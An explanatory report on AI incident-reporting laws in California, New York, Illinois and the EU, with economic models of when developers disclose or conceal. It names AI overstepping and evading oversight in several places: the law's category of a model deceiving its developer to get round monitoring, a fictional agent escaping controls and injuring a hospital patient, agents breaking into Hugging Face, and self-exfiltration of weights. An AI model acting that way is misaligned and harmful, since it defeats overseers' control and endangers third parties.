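# Disclosure and concealment when only some AI developers must report

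## Which AI developers must report, to whom, and about what

Several governments now require some developers of artificial intelligence (AI) to publish safety information about their most powerful models, or to tell a public office when something goes wrong with one. The European Union's requirements have applied since August 2025 and California's since January 2026. New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. None of these laws covers every developer or every accident. A developer may not be covered because it earns too little, used too little computing power, or works somewhere else, and an accident may not meet the legal definition of an incident.

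If one AI developer must report an incident and its competitor need not, the competitor might keep quiet and let the reporting firm take the bad press. Or it might report voluntarily, because customers begin to wonder about a company that never reports anything. Nobody has yet measured the causal effect of a partial reporting law on AI developers, so any prediction has to draw on economic theory, laboratory experiments, studies of other industries and the short record of AI companies. The effect also depends on which developers must report under the present rules, what they must report and to whom.

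A developer is *bound* if a law requires it to report or publish the matter in question, and *unbound* if not. The same company can be bound for one kind of event and unbound for another. *Mandatory disclosure* is information a firm gives because a law requires it, and *voluntary disclosure* is information it gives without a legal duty.

"Safety reporting" covers two kinds of report. A capability report describes what a model can do, how dangerous the developer thinks it could be, and what precautions the developer has taken. The developer writes it on its own schedule, usually around a release. An incident report describes an unplanned event, such as a theft or a loss of control, that often only the developer knows about. Anyone can see when a company has released a model without a capability report, but when a company files no incident report, outsiders often can't tell whether there was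 an incident.

Reporting rules also differ in who receives the disclosure. Some require developers to publish it on a website, where customers, journalists and rivals can read it. Others require a confidential report to a regulator, and then the public doesn't even learn that the report exists.

### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, classifies AI developers by computing power and revenue. It defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), including those used for fine-tuning and other later changes to the model. Anyone who has trained or started to train such a model is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar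 year. Most of the duties apply to large frontier developers.

| Duty under SB 53 | Frontier developer at or below $500 million | Large frontier developer | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic report with each new model: release date, languages, intended uses, restrictions | Yes | Yes | The public |
| Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments in that report, and of the part outside evaluators played | No | Yes | The public |
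| Safety framework, reviewed every year | No | Yes | The public |
| Summary of risk assessments about internal use, normally every three months | No | Yes | State government, in confidence |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Yes | Yes | State government, in confidence |

A "critical safety incident" is any of these four things:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury;
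- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model providing expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

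The first three categories all require actual harm. Suppose a model leaves its test environment, breaks into another company's systems and copies its customer records. If nobody is hurt and the damage stays under a billion dollars, the developer must report the incident to California only if the model also deceived the developer in the way the fourth category describes.

A frontier developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, which may be the police, within 24 hours. Both deadlines run from discovery, so a developer that monitors its models poorly may miss incidents and never have to report them.

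The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so smaller frontier developers must report incidents but face no fine if they don't. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a developer that makes no statement does not break that rule.

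Incident reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so journalists cannot use that law to obtain them. The Office of Emergency Services may pass them to the Legislature, the Governor, state agencies or the federal government. From 1 January 2027, the office must also produce an annual report for the Legislature and the Governor on the incidents it has reviewed. That report will contain only anonymised and aggregated information, so readers may learn roughly how many incidents developers reported, but probably not which developers reported them.

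Information can also come from employees. SB 53 protects those who handle critical safety risks if they take concerns to the Attorney General or a federal authority. For these employees, the law defines an incident more broadly, covering any general-purpose model and including a theft of model weights that damages only property. Their reports are also exempt from records requests.

Several of the law's limits came from bargaining. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the amendments that addressed opponents' concerns. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, excluded models below the computing threshold, limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm, replaced public disclosure of internal-use assessments with confidential summaries, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million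 to $1 million. In SB 53's findings, the Legislature acknowledges that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

The law firm Cleary Gottlieb thought most businesses would be relieved. Still, Ilan, Dunning and colleagues (2025) suggested in *California Enacts Landmark AI Safety Law But With Very Narrow Applicability* that companies below the thresholds consider voluntarily adopting similar frameworks as industry best practice.

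### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's law is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final, amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment brought the law much closer to California's. The earlier text defined a large developer by its spending on computing, while the amended text uses revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The New York State Legislature's *A. 9449* now has the same computing threshold, $500 million revenue threshold and four categories of incident as California's law.

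The deadline is much shorter, though. A frontier developer must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. Reports go to a new office inside the state's Department of Financial Services. They are confidential, and the first anonymised summary is not due until 2028. Penalties, which again apply only to large developers, reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York's law is also explicitly limited to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state.

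Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Unlike the other two states, Illinois requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits. The audit and safety framework requirements take effect on 1 January 2028. Developers must report incidents to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General within 72 hours, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). The limit is 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks, increasing transparency*. Like California's, the definition of an incident in the Illinois General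 Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* begins with theft of model weights that results in death or bodily injury. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as substantially harmonised and as a de facto national standard.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" once its training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure, and the European Commission can also designate smaller models. Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to track and document serious incidents and to report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for these models, and where appropriate to national authorities. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of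 laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The definition has no threshold of 50 people or a billion dollars. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the regimes up to June 2026 and concludes that the EU covers more models, more risks and a wider set of harms than any American state law.

A Code of Practice published in July 2025 sets out specific steps for complying with the Act. Under its safety and security chapter, a signatory sends a first report within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (including a model copying out its own weights), ten days for a death, and fifteen days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Signing is optional. The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon,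 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, Meta declined to sign, and none of the leading Chinese developers was on the list. A developer that doesn't sign, such as Meta, still has the duty in Article 55 and must show another way of meeting it, but the Code's specific deadlines don't apply to it.

In December 2026, only the Californian and European incident-reporting duties are in force. The European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026, by up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

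The federal government's position is less clear. In October 2026 a new White House task force said that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that the task force then put a Pentagon official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a process for such reports. The next day three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents. A demand from the White House may well influence a company that wants to stay on good terms with the government, but it is not a statute with a definition, a deadline and a penalty.

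### Four coverage gaps

A *coverage gap* is whatever a reporting rule leaves out, and the present rules have four.

The gap *by firm* arises because American state law exempts developers who stay below 10^26 operations, whatever their models do. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, illustrate the risk with a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers. It showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Nobody was attacked, but if someone launches such a worm, the developer of the underlying model may well not have to report it to any state.

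The gap *by event* consists of incidents that developers do not have to report even though the rules bind them. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Californian officials said the intrusion did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, takes the case as a sign that the rules need to cover near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not.

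The gap *by audience* leaves out people who might use the information. In California, an incident report goes only to the Office of Emergency Services, unless the state decides to share it with another part of government. This gap strongly affects how competitors behave. If the public cannot see which of the developers required to report have done so, it cannot compare their reports with the silence of a developer not required to report. Rivals cannot learn from the failure either.

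The gap *by place* arises because a jurisdiction's rules don't cover anything beyond its reach. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations is presumed to carry systemic risk under EU law but is not a frontier model under California law.

Several of these gaps affect models that a company uses only internally. Under SB 53, a developer must publish a report when it deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party. Giving outsiders access mainly for development or evaluation does not count. A laboratory can therefore use a powerful model for its own research for months, and let outside testers examine it, without publishing anything about it. Large developers must send the state confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but smaller frontier developers do not have to. The duty to report incidents does cover internal models, and California's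 reporting form must include a question about whether internal use was involved, but the same demanding definition of an incident applies. GovAI recommends that reporting rules expressly include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. In Europe, the Act's duties apply to models that a provider places on the market, so it is uncertain whether they cover purely internal models.

California has started to reconsider which events developers must report. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 18 September, asked state agencies for advice by 16 November on widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents". It also asked about independent checks on the documents that companies file. The recommendations appeared on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor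 Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they would expand incident reporting, have the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, and let it order an emergency shutdown. These are still proposals, and SB 53's 2025 definition of an incident remains in place. The state's Department of Technology also has until 1 January 2027 to advise the Legislature on whether the computing and revenue thresholds are still appropriate.

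### One incident, four developers

Suppose the same accident happens to four fictional companies in February 2027, when all three state laws are in force. Each company sells a model in America and Europe and also runs it as an agent on its own servers. The agent gets past the company's controls, enters a New York hospital's network and interferes with the system that schedules medication. One patient is seriously injured but recovers. The company finds out the next day, after the danger has passed.

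**Alder** is American, trained its model with 2 × 10^26 operations and has annual revenue of $4 billion. The accident is a loss of control causing bodily injury, so Alder must report it to California within 15 days and to New York and Illinois within 72 hours. Alder probably must also report it to the EU's AI Office, because the AI Act's definition covers serious harm to a person's health and has no requirement about where the person is. If Alder hides the accident, California and New York can each seek up to $1 million for a first violation, an amount equal to about two hours of Alder's revenue.

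**Birch** is also American and used the same amount of computing, but it earns $60 million. It owes California and New York the same incident reports by the same deadlines, but neither state's penalty clause applies to it. Its duties in Illinois are less clear because the two parties' summaries of the law differ on whether all frontier developers must report incidents or only large ones. The European Commission could fine Birch, so the strongest legal pressure on it to report an accident in New York may come from the EU.

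**Cedar** is based in Asia, earns $2 billion, trained a model above the American compute threshold and publishes its weights for anyone to download. Its formal legal position is the same as Alder's. SB 53 has no exemption for foreign companies or open weights, and New York's law applies because the model operates in New York. The AI Act's exemptions for open-source models do not cover those with systemic risk. But to enforce a penalty, an Attorney General must sue a company that may have no office or assets in the United States. And if the agent had been running on a customer's downloaded copy, Cedar might never have discovered the accident, in which case California's 15-day reporting period would never have started.

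**Dogwood** is an American developer that trained its model with 3 × 10^25 operations. It does not have to report to California or New York. SB 53 encourages reports about models below its threshold, but only from frontier developers, and Dogwood is not one. Dogwood could still fill in California's form as a member of the public. Its model is above the European threshold, so it would have to report an injury in New York to European regulators but not to New York.

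Suppose instead that the agent enters the hospital's network, copies some files and does $2 million of damage, but no patient is injured. Unless the model also deceived its developer in the way the fourth category describes, none of the four companies has to report to California or New York, and Alder is as free to keep quiet as Dogwood. Any duty to report in Europe would depend on whether the damage counts as serious harm to property or the breach falls under the Code. None of these laws requires any of the four companies to tell the public about the accident, so the hospital's other suppliers and patients would see the same thing whether or not a patient was injured.

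## Theory: what an audience can infer from silence

A hospital choosing between Alder and Dogwood in 2027 may know only that neither company has mentioned an accident. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied how much customers should infer from such silence, mostly about the quality of ordinary products. They start from the result that, under certain conditions, disclosure laws are unnecessary because customers can infer from a firm's silence that it has something to hide.

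### The unravelling argument

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981. Suppose five firms sell products with qualities of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Each firm knows the quality of its own product. Customers know the five levels but not which firm has which. They pay what they expect a product to be worth, so a product with an expected quality of 50 sells for $50. Any firm can prove its quality for free, for example by publishing test results.

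Suppose all five firms keep quiet at first. Customers expect the average from each, so every firm gets $50. The best firm could get $90 by publishing, so it does. Customers then know that the other four are worth less on average, which gives the next-best firm a reason to publish too.

| Qualities of the firms still silent | Price of a silent firm's product | Next firm to publish | Price it gets |
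|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | $50 | 90 | $90 |
| 10, 30, 50, 70 | $40 | 70 | $70 |
| 10, 30, 50 | $30 | 50 | $50 |
| 10, 30 | $20 | 30 | $30 |
| 10 | $10 | None | – |

Economists call this *unravelling*. Every firm but the worst discloses, because customers take silence as bad news. The rounds are only a way to explain the result, since in the model everybody thinks the whole sequence through at once. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) restates Grossman's point that a group of silent firms cannot last, because the best firm in it always wants to leave. Even the firm at 30 publishes its poor result, because customers would otherwise group it with the firm at 10.

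Silence is *informative* if it changes what an observer believes about the silent firm. Here it is perfectly informative, because customers can work out the last firm's quality without seeing its test result.

The unravelling argument assumes that disclosure is free, that customers can verify it, that they know the firm has the information, and that they draw the right conclusion when the firm says nothing. One of the main theoretical questions in *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) is why unravelling fails in practice. The review draws its evidence mainly from healthcare, education and finance.

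The argument depends on customers being able to trust what firms disclose. If a firm can claim a quality of 90 without proof, all five will, so customers will ignore the claims and pay $50 whichever firm they buy from. Polinsky and Shavell assume that a firm can publish its test results and have a reputable independent body attest to them. An AI evaluation that outsiders have repeated comes close to meeting that standard. A developer's own assurance that it found nothing alarming falls short, though California's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk makes it somewhat more credible.

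### When disclosure costs something

In Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model, disclosure is no longer free. If publishing a test costs $15, the firms at 90, 70 and 50 in the table above still publish. The firm at 50 keeps $35 by publishing, against $30 if it stays silent. But the firm at 30 would keep only $15 by publishing, and it gets $20 by staying silent along with the firm at 10. Unravelling therefore stops at this pair, and customers pay $20 for each of their products, overpaying for the one worth $10 and underpaying for the one worth $30.

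The same logic gives a cut-off when there are many firms. Let quality be spread evenly between 0 and 1, let disclosure cost c, and suppose that every firm below some quality t stays silent. Silent firms then have an average quality of t/2. A firm exactly at the cut-off must be indifferent between speaking and silence, so

t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c.

A cost of 0.1 therefore keeps the worst fifth of firms silent, and a cost of 0.5 silences everyone.

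Verrecchia had in mind a *proprietary cost*, the loss a firm suffers when rivals, litigants or others use what it discloses. A detailed account of an AI accident might help a plaintiff's lawyer, or show an attacker what to try next. Disclosure also involves more mundane expenses, such as independent validation, removing sensitive details of exploits, and coordinating with others (Ding 2026, *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*).

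Customers in this model pay the right price for silent firms as a group, but they can't tell a mediocre silent firm from a terrible one. The sharp division between good firms that disclose and bad firms that stay silent depends on every firm facing the same cost of disclosure. If the firms with the best results had the most to lose to rivals by disclosing, some of them would stay silent too.

### When the firm may have nothing to report

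Ronald Dye in 1985, and Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon in 1988, dropped a different premise, that every firm knows its own quality. Disclosure is free in their models, but a firm that never ran a test has no result to publish and can't prove that it never ran one. Customers therefore can't tell whether a silent firm has no result or is hiding one.

Let q be the probability that a firm has nothing to report, and let quality again be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Informed firms above a cut-off t disclose and those below it don't. The silent group then has two parts:

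- firms that know nothing, which make up a share q of all firms and have an average quality of 1/2;
- informed firms below the cut-off, which make up a share (1 − q)t and have an average quality of t/2.

The average quality of a silent firm is therefore

[q/2 + (1 − q)t²/2] ÷ [q + (1 − q)t].

An informed firm exactly at the cut-off must do equally well by speaking and by keeping quiet, so this average has to equal t. Multiplying out gives

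(1 − q)t² + 2qt − q = 0,

and the positive solution is

t = (√q − q)/(1 − q) = √q/(1 + √q).

In *Enforcement and disclosure*, Franke and Simons (2023) obtain the first of these two forms as a special case of a model that also includes a legal duty.

When q is 0.25, the cut-off is 0.5/1.5, or 1/3. An example with 100 firms confirms this. Twenty-five don't know their quality and stay silent, and their average quality is 1/2. Of the 75 that know their quality, a third are below 1/3, so another 25 stay silent, with an average of 1/6. The 50 silent firms together average 1/3, which is what the firm at the cut-off would get by disclosing.

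A few firms with nothing to report can let many more hide what they know. If only one firm in 100 has nothing to report, nine informed firms can hide behind it. If four have nothing to report, 16 can hide. The number of hiding firms peaks at 25, when q, the share of firms with nothing to report, is 0.25. It then falls because fewer firms know anything worth hiding. In this example, the share of silent firms with nothing to report is always √q, so when q is low, a customer is right to suspect that most silent firms are hiding something.

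As q approaches zero, the cut-off does too, and full unravelling returns. Anything that makes ignorance less believable therefore pushes informed firms to disclose. Disclosures by a firm's peers may also change q. But outside information can reduce disclosure. Chen and Jin (2026), in *When Public Signals Backfire*, find that people disclose less when a public signal about them is favourable.

Customers may also fail to work out what silence implies, as people in laboratory experiments often do. Suppose that every firm knows its quality and can disclose for free, but a share n of customers treat any silent firm as average. If prices reflect the average of all customers' estimates, the cut-off below which firms hide solves t = n/2 + (1 − n)t/2, so t = n/(1 + n). When half the customers are naive, a third of informed firms hide, the same share as when a quarter of firms have nothing to report.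 An outsider who saw only how many informed firms were hiding could not tell whether the cause was naive customers or firms with nothing to report. In a richer model where prices can also signal safety, Daughety and Reinganum likewise find that a small fraction of naively optimistic consumers weakens a firm's incentive to disclose.

### From product quality to a safety record

For an AI developer, "quality" can stand for its safety record, on a scale from 0 (most dangerous) to 1 (safest). The "price" is whatever the developer gains from being thought safe, such as sales, cheaper insurance, or an easier time with officials.

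Capability reports fit the theoretical models fairly well. When a company releases a powerful AI model, everybody knows it exists, and most people would expect the company to have tested it. The company probably has something to report, so a missing report looks suspicious. The fit isn't perfect, because evidence that an AI model can do something dangerous may also impress investors.

Incident reports fit these models much less well. Good firms drive unravelling by proving that they are good, but a developer that had no incidents can't easily prove it, and it normally stays quiet. The Dye model assumes that firms with nothing to report are average, whereas developers that had no incidents are safer than average.

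Suppose that 20 out of 100 developers have a serious accident in a given year, and nobody can verify a clean record. The 80 developers without an accident stay silent. If the other 20 hide theirs, a customer should think that any silent developer has a 20 per cent chance of having had one, the same as before. If ten of those 20 disclose their accidents, the chance for a silent developer falls to ten in 90, or 11 per cent. Unravelling can't start, because silence never raises the customer's estimate, while disclosing an accident raises it to 100 per cent.

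Silence could start to reveal accidents if outsiders could verify that a developer's record was clean. Suppose 80 developers have had no accidents, 20 have each had one and not reported it, and an auditor reads developers' logs and certifies 60 of the clean ones. A developer with neither a certificate nor a report then has a 50 per cent chance of having had an accident. The other 20 clean developers would hurry to get certified, leaving only those that had accidents uncertified. Illinois's annual audits could eventually provide some of this verification, but only if the auditors examine incident logs and the public learns what they found.

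### Choosing not to know

In the Dye model, chance determines whether a firm knows its own quality, but real developers choose which evaluations to run and how closely to monitor their models. A law that requires developers to disclose whatever they know gives them more reason to learn less.

Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, described a paradox in which a seller will forgo testing and disclosure only if disclosure is mandatory. Testing is free in their model, so when disclosure is voluntary, customers suspect that a silent seller tested its product and disliked the result. The seller tests and publishes to avoid that suspicion. When a disclosure duty is enforced, customers believe a seller that says it doesn't know its product's quality, because it would have had to tell them if it knew. The seller can then skip the test and charge the price of an average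 product, if it prefers that to the uncertain price it would get after testing.

Polinsky and Shavell add a cost of testing, which differs from firm to firm. Customers can see neither the cost nor whether a firm has tested. For example, using the straight-line demand curve from their appendix, suppose that each firm's product is equally likely to cause expected harm of $2 or $6 per unit, and that a firm earns (10 − h)²/4 million dollars when customers expect harm of h dollars per unit. The firm earns $16 million if customers know its product is the safer kind, $4 million if they know it is the more dangerous kind, and $9 million if they expect the average harm of $4.

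Under a duty to disclose, a firm that doesn't test earns $9 million. A firm that tests earns either $16 million or $4 million, with an average of $10 million. A test is therefore worth $1 million to the firm.

Without the duty, a firm with a good result publishes it and earns $16 million, while a firm with a bad result stays silent and can't be told apart from those that never tested. If two-thirds of firms test, half the silent firms are untested and half have had bad results, so customers expect harm of $5 and each silent firm earns $6.25 million. A firm that tests earns about $11.1 million on average, which makes the test worth nearly $4.9 million. That is more than it was worth under the duty, partly because the firm can conceal a bad result and partly because customers suspect firms that don't test.

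If the cost of testing is spread evenly between zero and about $7.3 million, two-thirds of firms test when disclosure is voluntary, but only about 14 per cent do when disclosure is mandatory.

| Out of 100 firms | Voluntary disclosure | Duty to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that test | 67 | 14 |
| Good results that customers see | 33 | 7 |
| Bad results that customers see | 0 | 7 |
| Bad results that firms hide | 33 | 0 |

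Voluntary disclosure produces more information in this example, but all of it is good news. A third of the firms know that their product is the dangerous kind and sell it anyway. Polinsky and Shavell show that either system can be better for society, depending on the numbers. With AI, the fear is of a rare and very large accident, so seven disclosed warnings could easily be worth more than 26 extra reassurances.

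The model also leaves out one of the main reasons to test, because firms in it can't use a bad result to improve the product. Even in the version with negligence law, they choose their level of care before they learn how harmful the product is. AI developers test partly to find faults they can fix before release, and a disclosure duty doesn't remove that motive. Testing would probably fall by less than the example suggests, though the duty could well reduce tests whose results a developer can't do much about.

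### What the result depends on

Liability can change the result. Under strict liability, a firm must compensate customers for all harm, however careful it was. Customers then no longer mind which product they buy, and Polinsky and Shavell find that mandatory and voluntary disclosure become equivalent. Under negligence law, where a careful firm pays nothing, the original result stands. Strict liability makes mandatory and voluntary disclosure equivalent only if the firm can pay for the harm. Birch, with revenue of $60 million, could not compensate the victims of a billion-dollar accident.

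Strict liability can also create new distortions. Lee's *Information acquisition and liability for unknowable risk* studies harms that nobody can discover until some customers have suffered them. A strictly liable seller may test too little because a whistle-blower might leak a bad result, or may test too much in secret so that it can drop or try to fix a harmful product before the public detects the harm. Whistle-blower protections like California's make bad results harder to hide, which is a benefit, but they could therefore also discourage developers from testing.

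Silence is also much more revealing when outsiders can see that a firm has tested. But making testing visible isn't always better. *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal 2022) models someone who repeatedly tests a product for a decision maker with stricter safety standards, who must choose whether to withdraw it. Under some conditions, both are better off when the testing is hidden and the tester can choose what to reveal.

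*Optimal Disclosure Mandate in Supply Chains* (Wong, Yang and Zhukov, 2024) finds that the best rule depends on what the firm already knows. When a firm doesn't know whether its supplier is causing harm, private investigation and voluntary disclosure produce the most information, because the firm then has a reason to look. When it does know, the case for visible investigation and mandatory disclosure is stronger. By analogy, a duty to report is safest for AI accidents that a developer can hardly miss, such as an injured patient, and more likely to backfire for events that somebody has to look for, such as a model deceiving its developer.

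Polinsky and Shavell also assume that each firm makes a different product with an independent risk. They note that if all firms sold the same product, each would have to consider how its disclosure affected the others. AI developers use similar methods, so a flaw in one company's model is often evidence about its rivals' models.

Tim Friehe and Elisabeth Schulte returned to the comparison of mandatory and voluntary disclosure in a 2026 *Economics Letters* article, which examines the roles of observability, product liability and correlation between product risks. Ding cites the article on how the choice between the two systems shapes testing, and warns that mandatory rules may change which evaluations AI developers run. A researcher comparing published results before and after a new law could then mistake a change in testing for a change in safety. An earlier paper by Friehe and Schulte, *Uncertain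 product risk, information acquisition, and product liability*, found that firms may gather too little information when they are not fully liable for harm, but that they can also gather too much.

### A duty to test

A duty to disclose can encourage firms to stay ignorant, and the obvious remedy is to require testing as well. Polinsky and Shavell accept that if a government could perfectly regulate what firms find out, it should also make them disclose it. Firms could not then avoid disclosure by choosing not to test.

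Perfect regulation is hard to achieve, however. American rules require bicycle makers to test their brakes for a 150-pound rider, but don't require them to test for heavier riders or to check how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must test how a mattress stands up to a flame for 30 minutes, but they don't have to test for longer or check whether the smoke is toxic. A firm can meet such rules and still know nothing about the risks the regulator didn't think of.

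*Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) studies sellers who choose which information to generate. Simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate such a market, and a planner could improve outcomes by raising the standard for a pass. If an AI law told developers to "test for cyber risk" but let them choose how, they might well all report the same simple pass.

For incidents, the equivalent of a duty to test is a duty to monitor. A useful rule would have to specify which systems a developer must log, how long it must keep the logs, and who reads them. The EU partly imposes such a duty by requiring developers to track and document serious incidents. California's deadlines start only when a developer discovers an incident, so they give developers no reason to look harder for incidents.

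### Silence from bound and unbound developers

If Alder, a bound developer, files no incident report, it may have had no reportable event, failed to notice one, or broken the law. Even if it had no reportable event, it may have had a serious accident, because the American state laws leave out many of them.

When developers have a duty to report, a regulator who receives the reports can infer something from silence, but how much depends partly on how many events the developers notice. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 out of 1,000 bound developers have a reportable event in a year, and that they notice 70 of these events and report 56. Of the 944 silent developers, 30 have had an event they don't know about and 14 are concealing one. The chance that a silent developer has had an event is therefore 4.7 per cent, down from 10 per cent before the regulator saw any reports. But no company monitors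 everything its models do. If the developers noticed only 20 of the 100 events and reported 16, the chance would be 8.5 per cent, and the regulator could infer very little from silence.

The number of bound developers that break the law depends on the chance of getting caught and the penalty. Suppose a developer gains G by hiding an incident but, if caught, loses that gain and pays a fine of F. If the chance of getting caught is d, the developer expects to gain from hiding the incident when (1 − d)G is greater than dF, that is, when d is less than G/(G + F). If the fine equals the gain, this holds whenever d is below one half.

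Franke and Simons build this calculation into a model in which only firms below a legal quality threshold must disclose, and the worst firms are the easiest to catch. If the fine equals the gain and the very worst firm is certain to be caught, informed firms in the bottom half of the range below the threshold disclose, while those in the upper half conceal. The hidden violations are therefore the milder ones.

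California's fine does not rise with the amount a developer gains by hiding an accident. If Alder would lose $50 million in business once an accident became known, a $1 million fine would deter it from hiding the accident only if the chance of getting caught were above 98 per cent. The real incentive to hide may be weaker than this example suggests. Incident reports to the state are confidential, so Alder might lose very few customers by reporting, and being exposed as a lawbreaker could cost it far more than the fine. Birch faces no state fine at all, so its silence deserves less trust than Alder's.

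Dogwood has no duty to report to California or New York. Its silence has the same possible explanations as Alder's, except that Dogwood can lawfully hide an accident from those states. It may have stayed silent because it judged the legal and commercial costs of disclosure too high, or because nobody expected it to disclose anything. Suppose that unbound developers also notice 70 out of every 100 events but voluntarily report only seven. A silent developer then has a 9.4 per cent chance of having had an event, barely below the regulator's initial estimate of 10 per cent.

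If Alder has reported three accidents to California and Dogwood has hidden three, the hospital will hear of no accidents from either company, and only the regulator can tell the two cases apart.

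## Theory: how a duty on some firms changes disclosure by the others

Suppose California published incident reports instead of keeping them confidential, so that Alder's three accidents became public. The hospital would learn about Alder, and perhaps about Dogwood, because the two companies build similar models in similar ways. Dogwood would then have to decide whether to disclose its own three accidents. In some economic models, a firm like Dogwood, which has no duty to report, discloses less than it would if no firm had to report (*crowding out*), while in others it discloses more (*crowding in*).

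### Relying on a rival's disclosure

The main argument for crowding out comes from Admati and Pfleiderer's *Forcing Firms to Talk* (2000). Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 4* sets out their model, in which two owners each want to sell a firm. The buyers could get more out of either firm than its owner can, so both sales ought to happen. But only the owners know what the firms are worth, and buyers suspect that an owner who accepts their offer is getting rid of a bad one. An owner can ease that suspicion by paying for a public signal of the firm's value, and a more precise signal makes a sale more likely. The two firms' values are correlated, so each signal also helps buyers value the other firm.

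A simple illustration shows what follows. Let each firm's best amount of disclosure be 1 minus half of its rival's:

d₁ = 1 − d₂/2 and d₂ = 1 − d₁/2.

Without any rule, each firm discloses 0.67, for a total of 1.33. If a law forces the first firm to disclose 1.0, the second firm's best choice falls to 0.5, and the total becomes 1.5. The law raises the first firm's disclosure by 0.33 but total disclosure by only 0.17.

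With its rival at 0.5, the bound firm would prefer to disclose 0.75, and the two firms would then gradually return to 0.67 each, but the law prevents this. Breuer, Hombach and Müller (2021), in *When you talk, I remain silent*, stress this constraint in explaining why they expected crowding out among German firms. The unbound firm can cut back safely because it knows that the bound firm can't do the same.

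The unbound firm's customers are no worse informed about that firm, either. If a rival's disclosure is worth half as much to them as the firm's own, they had 0.67 + 0.33 = 1 unit of information about the unbound firm before the law and have 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 unit afterwards. Their information about the bound firm rises from 1 unit to 1.25.

The loss grows with the number of unbound firms. Suppose one firm is bound and nine are not, and each unbound firm cuts its disclosure by half of any increase in the total disclosed by all the other firms. Together, the nine firms' cuts cancel nine-tenths of the disclosure the law added.

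Firms disclose too little when left alone because, as Pfleiderer put it in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Corporate disclosure*, "I don't get paid for the benefit I'm creating for someone else." This is an argument for regulation, but Admati and Pfleiderer found that a minimum standard only sometimes improves welfare, and they doubted that one rule would suit every industry.

Their model doesn't always produce crowding out. Smith explains that the first information a firm discloses may raise the chance of a sale too little to justify disclosing it. A firm might then disclose nothing unless its rival has already given buyers information that its own can add to, and a legal minimum could move both firms from a low level of disclosure to a high one.

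Competition for attention can also reverse the result. In a 1989 model by Michael Fishman and Kathleen Hagerty, each investor has time to study only one firm's disclosure, so a firm that improves its disclosure takes attention away from the others. An unbound firm might then publish more to win back attention. This seems more likely for announcements of what an AI model can do than for accidents, because a developer with a poor safety record would prefer that people study Alder instead.

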